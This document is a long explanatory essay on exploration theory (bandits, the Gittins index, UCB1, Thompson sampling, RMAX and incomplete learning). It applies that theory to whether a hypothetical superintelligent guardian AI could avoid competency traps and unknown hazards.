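# Can optimal exploration protect a superintelligent guardian from competency traps and unknown hazards?

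## Why a capable protector might stop learning

A protector is a hypothetical superintelligent AI, aligned with human interests, whose task is to guard humanity against catastrophes over a very long time. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, defines a superintelligent system as one that can quickly learn to far outperform an intelligent person at nearly every intellectual task.

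The worry that such a system might stop learning comes from the observation that when organizations get good at what they do, everything else looks worse by comparison. Whether the same could happen to an ideal learner is a question for the mathematics of exploration, which studies how an agent should divide its effort between trying uncertain options to learn about them (exploration) and using the option that currently looks best (exploitation).

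### Proposals for a guardian

The most general version of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and hardly show itself in daily life.

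Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason for wanting a capable protector. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but argues that general protection would require two things the world now lacks: policing good enough to intercept almost any individual who prepares an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to hold states to agreements when their security is at stake.

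*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes something closer to a full protector. Its "AI Nanny" has mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and it holds off the Singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) either permanently or until humanity understands how to bring it about well. Goertzel suggests that people may come to want an AI Nanny to defend them against AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A full protector would be much more intelligent than the AI Nanny and would have to do its job indefinitely.

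Nielsen is much less comfortable with guardians. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, not only the chance that it escapes control. *Which Future?* (2026) adds that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of unsuspected threats in nature, while defences often depend on whole societies and develop only as fast as institutions can act. Nielsen also considers surveillance that relies on trusted authorities a single point of failure.

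When one state among many stagnates, Bostrom notes, rivals overtake or invade it, its people emigrate, and ideas from elsewhere seep in. None of this can happen to a bad singleton, because nothing exists outside it. A related point applies to firms, which specialize and then die when the world changes, leaving new firms to take their place. In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) think this cycle may well be efficient for the economy even though it kills individual firms. If a world's only protector specialized in the same way, there would be no other to replace it.

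Still, Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must be as rigid as a large bureaucracy. A good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself, or use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. The comparison with firms therefore suggests how a singleton might stop learning, but doesn't establish that it would.

### How practice turns into a trap

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organizations learn which procedure to use while also getting better at the one they are using. An office that compares two software systems has usually had more practice with one of them, so the comparison mixes up each system's potential with the staff's familiarity with it.

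Practice raises skill, skill raises returns, and higher returns encourage more practice. If the favoured procedure also has the most potential, this is efficient specialization. A competency trap arises when good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to build up experience with it, leaving too little experience with a better procedure to make that one worth using. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine in cars as familiar examples.

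Aircraft factories give an idea of how strong the effect can be. Research from the 1930s and the Second World War, reviewed by Levitt and March, found that the labour cost of the nth airframe roughly follows Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first and a is a constant. With an illustrative value of a = 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by a fifth, so an old method whose first unit cost 100 costs about 11 by the thousandth. A new method that starts at 60 is 40 per cent cheaper at any equal level of practice. But its first unit costs more than five times what the old method costs now, and it needs some 250 units of practice to overtake the old method if that stays in use, so a manager who compares only current costs never switches.

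The trap isn't inevitable. According to Levitt and March, a new routine tends to displace the familiar one if its potential is sufficiently greater. They add that learning quickly which routine to prefer raises the risk of settling on the wrong one, while improving quickly at a new routine lowers it. A superintelligence would presumably do both quickly, so we can't infer from its speed alone whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

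*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains why learning favours the familiar. Returns from exploration are less certain than returns from exploitation, arrive later, and tend to appear further from whoever did the exploring. Returns from basic research differ from those of product development in these ways. Because feedback on the familiar option is quick and precise, any process that adjusts behaviour to feedback will improve exploitation first. March concluded that such processes are likely to work well in the short run but destroy themselves in the long run.

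The same paper contains a small simulation in which learning stops completely. Reality has 30 features, each with one of two values. Fifty individuals hold beliefs about them, and so does an organizational "code", the body of received opinion. In each period, individuals move towards the code, while the code moves towards the majority view among individuals who know more of the truth than it contains. Eventually everyone agrees, and any remaining errors become permanent. Knowledge ended up highest when the code learned fast and individuals adopted it slowly, because slow adopters kept their different beliefs long enough for the code to learn from them. A protector that ran as thousands of copies and shared every conclusion at once would resemble a group of very fast adopters, which ended up with less knowledge. But a protector could also observe reality, which neither the individuals nor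 the code can do in the model, so there no surprise can restart learning.

Levinthal and March also describe the opposite condition, a failure trap, in which an organization drops each disappointing new idea for another before practising it enough to make it work. They think the success trap is more common, and power makes it worse. An organization strong enough to shape its environment becomes skilled at doing so but loses the ability to respond to it. This loss shows only when a force beyond its control arrives. Preparing in advance is also difficult, because the organization can't say exactly which knowledge it will need, yet waiting until the need arises leaves too little time to learn.

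For a guardian, Levinthal and March's most telling example is nuclear safety. Major accidents are so rare that safety staff almost never experience one, so Levinthal and March expect them to overestimate their ability to prevent accidents. Even a century without a catastrophe would hardly show whether the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The probability of such a record is about 90 per cent at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower.

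Only part of this would carry over to a protector. Levinthal and March attribute some of the neglect of exploration to turnover among decision makers, which makes distant returns count for little, and some to rivals, who can copy a discovery while the explorer alone bears the failures. Neither cause would apply to an agency that expects to stay in sole charge for thousands of years. The effect of practice would remain, as would the delay and the scarcity of informative failures, because these come with the task regardless of who performs it. However, the three papers describe organizations that follow routines and compare their results with targets, so they prove nothing about an ideal reasoner.

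### Defences as arms of a bandit

Formal work on exploration usually begins with the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a numerical reward whose average the agent doesn't know and can learn only by trying the arm. March described the same problem as an investment choice between using present information to improve present returns and giving up something now for information that will improve later returns. He also noted that new alternatives may appear, rewards may depend on what others do, and rewards may change over time, which makes the environment nonstationary.

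A protector's arms would be ways of spending effort, such as hardening a known defence against engineered viruses, extending surveillance, or starting research in an area of physics where no threat has yet been found. The reward could be the harm averted in each period. Averted harm is hard to observe, as the clean century illustrates, so a protector would probably rely on substitutes such as foiled plots, near misses and exercises. But these exist mainly for dangers that somebody is already watching, so the evidence favours the familiar arms from the start.

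The agent needs initial beliefs about what rewards the arms might give. Its hypothesis space is the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability, and its prior is the set of probabilities it gives them before it has evidence. It also needs a discount factor, usually written γ, which is a number between 0 and 1 that it multiplies a reward by for each period of delay. An agent with γ closer to 1 is more patient.

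The plain bandit treats routines as fixed, a simplification that Levitt and March complained of in basic accounts of learning. An arm's average reward stays the same however often the agent has pulled it. A Markov decision process (MDP) can account for practice by including skill in the state, because actions in an MDP bring rewards and also change the state from which the agent acts next. An MDP can also contain irrecoverable states, such as human extinction, from which no later action restores the lost value.

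A very small MDP with invented numbers illustrates the competency trap. The established defence yields 10 per period. An untried one yields 4 in each of the first five periods, while the protector is still learning to use it, and 12 in every period after that. A protector that considers only the next period's reward will keep the old defence. Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, switching is better if 4 + 8γ⁵ > 10, which means a γ above about 0.944.

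Now suppose the protector is unsure whether the new defence will improve, and its prior gives only a 10 per cent chance that the yield will reach 12. Otherwise the yield stays at 4, and after five periods the protector finds this out and goes back to the old defence. The condition becomes 4 + 6.2γ⁵ > 10, and the threshold for γ rises to about 0.9935. A Bayes-optimal agent does this kind of calculation correctly for every course the evidence might take. It maximizes expected discounted reward under its own prior, including the value of future learning.

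Suppose the protector falls short of that threshold and stays with the old defence, when the new one would have reached 12. This is incomplete learning, in which an agent stops gathering evidence before it has found the best option. The agent's regret is the reward it has lost by not following the best policy from the start, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. After a hundred periods the protector has collected 1,000 and the best policy would have collected 1,160, so the regret is 160, and it grows by 2 each period after that. The protector cannot detect this loss from its own records, because the old defence goes on yielding 10.

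One remedy is an exploration bonus, extra value that an agent assigns to options it knows little about. Levinthal and March made a similar point about organizations, remarking that false feedback about the high value of exploration can break the trap.

### Three kinds of ignorance

All of these sums include only worlds already in the agent's hypothesis space, and a protector could be ignorant in ways they don't cover.

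Nuclear war is a known hazard of unknown probability. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Bostrom notes that scholars still dispute how much of that was luck. A learner can at least try to estimate the probability by studying crises and near misses.

People thought of atmospheric ignition and then gave it a very low probability. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed them in 1945.

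Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, illustrates a danger that nobody has conceived of with an imaginary planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers fire, and its sand is magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Fire is essentially unknown there. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would light the sand, the heat would break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire would consume everything in its path. The inhabitants would need to know a good deal of chemistry to find this even plausible. Nielsen points out that people on Earth have been in a similar position. Anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it absurd that two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when they came together.

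A hazard of this sort is an unknown unknown, one that none of the agent's hypotheses describes. The agent is unaware of it, which is different from giving it a low probability. An agent whose hypothesis space does not contain the true world is called misspecified. A Bayesian agent multiplies its prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so two independent observations that are each a thousand times likelier if a hazard is real will raise its odds from one in a million to even. But no observation can raise the probability of a hazard if the agent starts by giving it none.

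Real cases don't always fit these categories neatly. Before Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, the scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction. Bostrom reports that lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. The scientists knew that lithium-7 was in the bomb, but their range didn't allow for its contribution. This is worrying for a protector, because the scientists had stated their uncertainty and still had no warning of the larger yield.

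### Two questions and four positions

The first question is whether optimal exploration gets an agent out of a competency trap when the better method is already among its hypotheses. Answering that might not settle the second question, which is whether any formal exploration strategy still works when there are unknown unknowns.

Optimists argue that an agent that is patient enough and explores optimally will try unpractised methods for long enough to find the best one. But other results show that an agent can be entirely rational given its prior and still settle permanently on a worse option. More radical critics accept the optimists' theorems but argue that exploration still fails against hazards outside the hypothesis space, because the agent's calculations assign no value to looking for them. Others reply that the hypothesis space can grow if the agent starts with an extremely broad set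 of hypotheses or repairs its models when they begin to fail.

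## The case that a patient, optimal explorer escapes the trap

Optimists think short-sightedness causes the competency trap. A process that adjusts to recent feedback undervalues exploration, whose returns are slow and uncertain. But a Bayes-optimal agent takes those returns into account, and a protector that expects to serve for thousands of years has good reason to discount them only slightly.

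The optimistic case takes theorems about learners in general and applies them to a protector.

### Short-sighted choosers get stuck

There is good evidence that short-sightedness alone can trap a learner. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who arrive one at a time and choose between two products. Each customer sees the full record of earlier choices and results, but nobody explores for the sake of those who come later. The paper proves that nearly all the customers may choose the worse product, with a probability that does not shrink towards zero as more of them arrive. Expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of customers, whereas with a good bandit algorithm it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Pessimism about poorly tested products leads to similar failures, but even a small minority of strong optimists greatly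 improves the results.

These customers have all the available evidence but no reason to care about the future. A protector has a reason, because it will also be choosing in later periods. But the model leaves out the effect of practice. A product stays the same however many people use it, so the result explains lasting ignorance about the better option but does not cover growing skill at the worse one.

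### What one trial is worth

Suppose a known defence yields 0.6 in every period. An untried defence yields 1.0 in every period with probability e and 0.2 otherwise, and a single trial reveals which. The protector has discount factor γ.

The expected reward from the trial itself is 0.2 + 0.8e, which is 0.4 − 0.8e less than the known defence pays. If the trial succeeds, the protector gains an extra 0.4 in every later period, worth 0.4γ/(1−γ) today. If it fails, the protector goes back to the known defence and loses nothing more. A trial is therefore worthwhile when

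0.4e · γ/(1−γ) > 0.4 − 0.8e.

At e = 0.3 this requires a γ above 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent with γ = 0.5 would never run the trial, even though the new defence has a three in ten chance of being much better. The condition is equivalent to e > (1−γ)/(2−γ), and for a very patient agent the right-hand side is close to 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 the trial is worthwhile for any e above about 0.0099, and an agent with γ = 0.999 will try a defence that has only a one in a thousand chance of success.

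Patience has this effect because the agent loses from a failure only once but benefits from a success indefinitely. Small-scale testing helps too. If the protector can put a tenth of its effort into the trial and the rest into the old defence, the threshold at γ = 0.99 falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

But at e = 0, the condition becomes 0 > 0.4, which no discount factor can satisfy. An agent that gives the better defence zero probability will therefore never try it, however patient it is. A hazard that no hypothesis describes also starts with zero probability.

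Escaping a competency trap usually takes more than one trial. Suppose the new defence yields 0.2 in each of n periods of practice, and the agent learns its true value only afterwards. Practising is then worthwhile when the success probability e exceeds γ⁻ⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten periods of practice, e must exceed about 0.106, over ten times the threshold for a single trial. If practice takes 69 periods, it isn't worthwhile even when success is certain. With γ = 0.999, the same 69 periods are worthwhile if e exceeds about 0.07. The decision therefore depends on how patient the agent is relative to the time practice takes, and a horizon of thousands of years doesn't help an agent that discounts steeply.

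### The Gittins index

A real protector would have many untried defences, and the result of each trial could change which one it should try next. With ten options that can each be in a hundred states of knowledge, there are 10²⁰ combinations to plan for. John Gittins found a way to score each option separately. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell how a well-known researcher, on hearing that somebody had solved the bandit problem, replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that could be solved.

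The Gittins index of an arm is the sure payment per period that would make an agent indifferent between two courses. It could take the payment from now on, or it could play the arm at least once more and switch to the payment whenever it liked. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff*, explain the classical formula, which amounts to the highest value, over all rules for when to stop, of

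E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] / E[1 + γ + γ² + …].

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from successive plays, E is the expected value, and both sums end when the agent stops under the rule. The index is therefore the highest discounted average reward the agent can expect from the arm.

In the trial example, the best rule for the untried defence is to try it once, then keep using it forever if it succeeds and stop if it fails. At e = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the untried defence has an index of about 0.98, far above the known defence's 0.6, even though the expected reward from the first trial is only 0.44. At γ = 0.5 the index falls to 0.57, which is below 0.6, so the agent stays with the known defence.

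Scully and Terenin prove that, when the arms are independent and change only when played, a policy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest index. An arm keeps its state while the agent plays others, so the agent can return to it later and find the same prospects. The agent therefore needs to know only how each arm compares with a fixed alternative, without considering the other arms.

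A small example in the same paper shows why an optimal agent may first try the option that is less likely to succeed. The agent pays 1 for each box it opens and can keep the contents of only one. It has already opened a box containing 10. Box A contains 14 with probability one half, box B contains 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise each is empty. If the agent could open only one more box, A would be better, with an expected net result of 11 against 10.6 for B. But the agent may open the second box if the first is empty, so starting with B gives 11.4, while starting with A gives 11.3. The indices are 13 for B and 12 for A, so ranking the boxes by index gives the right order without this enumeration. By the same logic, a protector might first test a defence that has a small chance of being a very large improvement, even if another defence is more likely to be a modest one.

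But the theorem does not hold when evidence about one arm bears on another, when new arms appear arbitrarily, or when the agent can take an option without inspecting it first. Scully and Terenin report that index policies often still perform well in such cases but are no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Defences are not independent, since one discovery about viruses may change the prospects of every defence against them.

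A further difficulty is that skills fade without use, so an arm can change even while the agent leaves it alone. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013) analyses a bandit that closely resembles a competency trap, in which the risky arm's expected return rises when the agent plays it and declines when the agent plays the safe arm instead. Its examples are job search and schoolwork, where effort today makes tomorrow's lessons easier.

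They prove that an index of the same form as Gittins's still gives the optimal policy, and that the agent should play the risky arm first if it plays it at all. The information then arrives sooner and the skill has no time to decay, while the safe arm doesn't get worse with waiting. So in this model the effect of practice is a reason to explore early, which supports the optimistic case. But the agent may still abandon a better arm after a run of bad luck. And a protector that has used one defence for a century starts with its other skills already faded, perhaps so far that trying them no longer looks worthwhile.

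### Methods that return to neglected options

The Gittins index maximizes discounted reward on average over the worlds in a prior. Much of the later work instead uses the standard of low regret in every world the model allows, with no discounting. This standard is more demanding for an agent that wants to avoid the trap, because it rules out doing badly even in worlds the agent considers unlikely.

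National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a memoir of the statistician, describes a simple scheme from 1952 for choosing between two arms. The agent plays whichever arm has the better average so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it plays the arm it has tried less often. In the long run, its average reward approaches that of the better arm. A protector could copy this by scheduling tests of neglected defences in advance.

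A calendar takes no account of what the agent has learned. Upper confidence bounds do. In the version that Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls UCB1, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent starts by trying each arm once. After that it always plays the arm with the highest value of

(average reward so far) + √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often the agent has played that arm. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true average stays within one bonus of its observed average throughout.

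With T = 10,000, an arm tried ten times has a bonus of about 1.36. Even if all ten trials failed, the arm scores higher than a defence that has averaged 0.6 over thousands of uses, so the agent keeps testing it. This also guards against the failure trap, in which an organization drops new ideas after a few disappointments.

The proof that UCB1 works limits how often the agent can play an inferior arm. When the agent plays one, that arm's score is at least as high as the best arm's score, which is at least the best arm's true average. The inferior arm's score exceeds its own true average by at most twice its bonus, so the gap Δ between the two true averages is also at most twice that bonus. The bonus shrinks each time the agent plays that arm, so the agent can play it only about 8 ln T / Δ² times in T rounds. With a gap of 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 460 plays and a regret of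 184, and both numbers grow only with the logarithm of T.

If the agent doesn't know T, it can use the current round number t in the formula instead. The bonus of a neglected arm then rises without limit, because ln t keeps growing while n stays the same, so the agent will always come back to that arm eventually.

Every good learner has to do something like this. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) reports that Robbins's scheme already brought the average regret per round to zero, but nobody knew how small the total could be. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) found the answer and introduced the upper confidence bound. Its theorem shows that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every power of t in every world the model allows, that regret must eventually grow at least as fast as a constant times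 ln t.

For arms that either succeed or fail, Slivkins gives the constant as a sum over the inferior arms. Each arm contributes its gap divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish that arm from the best one. *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a later paper by Lai, showed that a class of upper-confidence rules is optimal in the long run both by this standard and on average over a prior. This matters for the optimistic case because it suggests that the two standards agree when the horizon is long and the agent does not discount.

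The theorem applies to the trap because an agent that permanently stops testing an arm keeps losing reward at a constant rate in any world where that arm is the best. An agent that does well in every world can therefore never stop testing.

But the tests can become extremely rare. If the two success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, a good learner has to play the worse arm about 49 ln t times in t rounds in the long run, which is roughly 450 times in ten thousand rounds and 680 times in a million. By the millionth round, it tests that arm only about once in 20,000 rounds. A protector that made one choice a day would reach this point after about 2,700 years and would then test the neglected defence about once every 56 years.

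Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces both the method and the bandit problem itself to work by William Thompson on clinical trials. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the method for arms that succeed or fail. For each arm, the agent counts S successes and F failures, then draws a random success rate from a Beta(S+1, F+1) distribution, which represents its current beliefs about that arm. It plays the arm with the highest draw. The agent therefore plays each arm with exactly the probability it gives to that arm being the best. Over T rounds with K arms, the expected regret is at most of order √(KT ln T).

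If an old defence has a long record of succeeding 60 per cent of the time, one that the agent has never tried has about a 40 per cent chance of getting the higher draw. That chance falls to 16 per cent after the new defence fails once and to about 6 per cent after it fails twice, but it never reaches zero.

Thompson sampling is cruder than the Gittins policy but gives up surprisingly little. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) show that it makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average over the prior, as any other policy, where a mistake is any round in which the agent fails to play the best arm. An early version of the language model GPT-5.6 produced the proof. Like the Gittins theorem, the result requires independent arms that change only when played. It also holds when later mistakes are discounted. The guarantee is useful because an agent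 stuck in a competency trap makes a mistake in every round. However, it gives all mistakes in a round the same weight, and a protector would care a great deal about which ones it made.

In the trial example with γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, a Bayes-optimal agent runs the trial at once, while Thompson sampling takes 100 periods on average to run it. With e = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent never runs the trial, while Thompson sampling takes 1,000 periods on average. When an agent considers an alternative very unlikely to be better, whether it escapes the trap can therefore depend on which standard of good exploration it follows.

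### RMAX and exploration that needs a plan

A protector's choices also change its circumstances. It may have to build up a skill or put equipment in place before it can learn anything about a new defence, so exploring can take a plan with many steps. RMAX, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, does this in Markov decision processes. As Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, describe it, the agent proceeds like this:

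1. It begins with an invented model in which every action, in every state, leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever.
2. It works out the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps, or until it has learned something new.
3. It keeps count of how often it has taken each action in each state. When the count for a state-action pair reaches a threshold K₁, the agent treats the pair as known and replaces the invented entry with the frequencies and rewards that it has observed.
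4. It works out a new policy for the corrected model and continues until it knows every pair.

Because everything unknown looks as rewarding as possible, the model can hardly underestimate the reward available in the real world. If the agent's policy keeps it among known pairs, where the model is accurate, the policy earns close to the maximum possible reward. If the policy leads to an unknown pair, the agent learns something about it. The agent therefore either earns a near-optimal reward or has a good chance of learning. The learning must eventually end, because there are finitely many pairs and the agent has to visit each one only K₁ times.

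The guarantee is relative to policies whose average reward, from any starting state, is no more than ε below its long-run level from step T onward. With probability greater than 1 − δ, RMAX learns a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best of these, in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Brafman and Tennenholtz designed it for zero-sum games as well, so an opponent working against the agent doesn't necessarily defeat it.

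In the small MDP described earlier, the old defence yields 10 per period, while the new one yields 4 during five periods of practice and 12 after that. RMAX initially assigns the maximum reward to the unknown practised state, so it goes through the poor periods to reach it. Over t periods, the new defence yields 12 − 40/t on average, which comes within 1 of its long-run level after 40 periods. T must therefore be at least 40 if ε is 1. If the required T is unknown, the agent can start at T = 1 and increase it.

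However, polynomial time can still be very long. When ε is small, K₁ is roughly the cube of 4|S|T·Rmax/ε, where |S| is the number of states and Rmax is the maximum reward. The small MDP has six states, one for each number of completed practice periods from zero to five. With T = 40, Rmax = 12 and ε = 1, K₁ is about 1.5 trillion, so the agent would have to take each action in each state that many times before the pair counted as known under the proof. An actual agent might need far fewer visits, and in a world without randomness one would be enough. But the theorem shows only that the agent eventually escapes the trap, not that it does so within the lifetime of a civilization.

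### When there is always more worth learning

In the settings so far, exploration either stops or becomes very rare. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a setting in which an optal agent explores forever without slowing down. A student is trying to learn the digits of π from a teacher who only marks answers. Every day the student submits a string of digits of any length. If the string matches the beginning of π, the student earns a reward that rises with the string's length. If any digit is wrong, the student receives a penalty that also rises with length.

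In one setting, a student who knows k digits can earn 2ᵏ every day by repeating them. An attempt at the next digit succeeds with probability one quarter and then pays 2ᵏ⁺¹, while a failed attempt costs 2ᵏ. An attempt therefore loses money on average that day, but each success doubles what the student can earn on every later day.

They prove that always exploring is not optimal for the student, because the penalties accumulate and nothing offsets them, and neither is ever stopping, because there is always another digit that would double the income. For any finite horizon, the best policy is to choose at random whether to explore, with the same positive probability of exploring every day. They conjecture that, in the setting just described, this probability approaches one half as the horizon grows.

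An agent like this would be an excellent protector, since it would never let its research dwindle, however well its current defences worked. But the theorem depends on unbounded rewards and infinitely many actions. Arumugam and colleagues note that when rewards are bounded, there is always an optimal policy that eventually turns to exploitation. A protector's reward is the harm it averts, which in any one period can't exceed the value of everything it protects. If that value has a ceiling, the theorem doesn't apply. An optimist could answer that civilization may grow without limit, so there will be more and more to protect. Even then, the growth would have to depend on what the protector learns, since growth that happens anyway would give it no extra reason to explore.

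### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that the agent starts with a list of options. UCB1 begins by trying every arm once, so it needs to know what the arms are. RMAX can discover new states, but Halpern and colleagues point out that it assumes the agent already knows every action it could take. A protector that has never thought of a kind of defence can't assign it an exploration bonus.

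The agent's model must also include the true world as a possibility. For the Gittins index and Thompson sampling, the prior must give the truth some probability. UCB1 has no prior but still assumes that each arm's rewards come independently from a fixed distribution, and RMAX assumes a finite MDP with fixed dynamics. If the world changes in ways that the model leaves out, an agent that tests on a logarithmic schedule may notice much too late.

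Optimal exploration protects an agent only if its mistakes are survivable. In a bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1, a bad choice loses at most 1, and the agent can choose again in the next round. RMAX heads for whatever it hasn't yet learned about. Its guarantee rates each policy by the long-run average reward from the worst possible starting state. If one state is extinction, with a reward of zero forever after, every policy is rated zero and RMAX meets its guarantee whatever it does, so the theorem is still true but offers no protection.

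Finally, the agent has to receive informative feedback, and for rare catastrophes there is hardly any. Suppose one defence leaves a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another leaves 1 in 10,000, and the protector learns only whether a catastrophe occurred. By Lai and Robbins's formula, even the best learner would in the long run have to use the worse defence for about 700 ln t of the first t years, or nearly 10,000 of the first million. The calculation also assumes that the protector survives each catastrophe and keeps learning. An optimist therefore has to assume that near misses, exercises or simulations can tell the protector much more about its defences than catastrophes themselves would.

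## The case that an optimal learner can still settle on a worse option

Lai and Robbins's theorem implies that an agent that has to do well in every world its model allows can never stop testing an arm. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future can stop, because it maximizes an average over its prior. That average may be highest if the agent gives up on an arm after a few bad results, even though the arm is sometimes the best one. The agent may therefore never learn which arm is best, even if its hypotheses included the true world from the start.

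### Giving up after bad luck

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how customers respond to prices. Each price in a finite set is an arm of the bandit, and the seller maximizes discounted profit. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe the question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. Rothschild showed that, in general, the seller is not certain to learn it. With positive probability, the seller settles on the wrong price and keeps it forever.

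Once an agent permanently switches arms, its belief about the abandoned arm stops changing, so its reason for avoiding that arm remains.

In the previous section's example, a single trial revealed everything. Suppose instead that the results are noisy. A known defence succeeds in half of all periods. A new one succeeds in either two thirds or one third, and the protector starts with even odds between the two. Each success then doubles the odds that the new defence is good, and each failure halves them. If the defence is good, the odds tend to rise, but a run of bad luck can still push them down. A protector that gives up once failures outnumber successes by k will abandon a good defence with probability 1/2ᵏ.

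The best k depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the protector plays on until failures have gained one more on successes. Let a be the average of γ to the power of the waiting time if the defence is good, counting zero if the wait never ends. A good defence fails at once with probability 1/3, and otherwise it has two steps to lose instead of one, so a = γ(1/3 + 2a²/3). This gives a = (3 − √(9 − 8γ²))/(4γ), and the same average for a bad defence is 2a. Each period of play gains 1/6 of a success if the defence is good and loses 1/6 if it is bad. Playing on is therefore worthwhile when

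odds × (1 − a) > 1 − 2a.

| Discount factor | Excess of failures at which the protector gives up | Chance of abandoning a good defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 0.999 | 8 | 1 in 256 |

Every row describes an optimal policy, yet the chance of error is never zero. It is much larger for a defence that looks unpromising at first. With γ = 0.99 and starting odds of 1 to 16, the protector gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes by one, so it abandons a good defence half the time. With starting odds of 1 to 32, it never tries the defence.

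Francetich and Kreps (2019) point out in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that as long as an agent discounts future rewards, there is some probability that it optimally settles on an inferior arm. The loss then continues forever, so the agent's expected long-run regret is infinite. In the example with γ = 0.99 and even odds, there is a 1/64 probability that the new defence is good and the protector abandons it. Expected regret therefore grows by 1/384 of a success per period, or about 2,600 successes over a million periods. Discounted to the start, this loss is worth at most 0.26 of a success. By the agent's own calculation, further trials would have sacrificed more than that.

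### Planning too few steps ahead

Even an agent that cares a lot about the future can get stuck on a worse option if it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Francetich and Kreps study an agent that chooses a set of tools in each period and learns only about the tools it has chosen. Different sets can share tools, so the sets are not independent arms and the Gittins index does not apply. With four or more tools, they consider the exact optimum out of reach except in very special cases, so any real agent would have to approximate it.

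One of their examples has two tools. Tool A is always worth 5, while tool B is worth 10 on some days and 1 on others. Each day, the agent gets the value of the better tool it carries, minus 1 for each tool it carries. B is worth 10 on either one day in ten or nine days in ten, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that it is one in ten.

Carrying A alone yields 4. Carrying both yields 3.54 on average and shows what B was worth that day. If B is worth 10 on the first day, the probability that tens are common rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and A alone is still the better choice. An agent that plans only one experiment ahead therefore carries A alone forever, however close its discount factor is to 1, because no result from carrying both for a day would change what it does next. If tens are in fact common, it gets 4 a day when B alone would have yielded 8.1.

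An agent that plans two experiments ahead notices that two tens in a row would raise the probability to 45 per cent, which is enough to justify carrying B from then on. It runs the experiment if γ is above about 0.955. But Francetich and Kreps show that for any fixed number of steps, some prior will keep an agent that plans that far ahead stuck at every discount factor. This matters for competency traps because a new method may need a long period of practice before it shows any encouraging results. A protector could plan much further ahead than people can, but it would also face far more than two tools.

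### Choices that teach less and less

Rothschild's seller stops learning abruptly, but in other models learning fades while the agent is still adjusting its behaviour. In McLennan's (1984) *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, a seller can charge any price in a range and faces one of two possible demand curves. At the price where the curves cross, a customer is as likely to buy under one curve as under the other, so a seller who charges that price learns nothing from the result.

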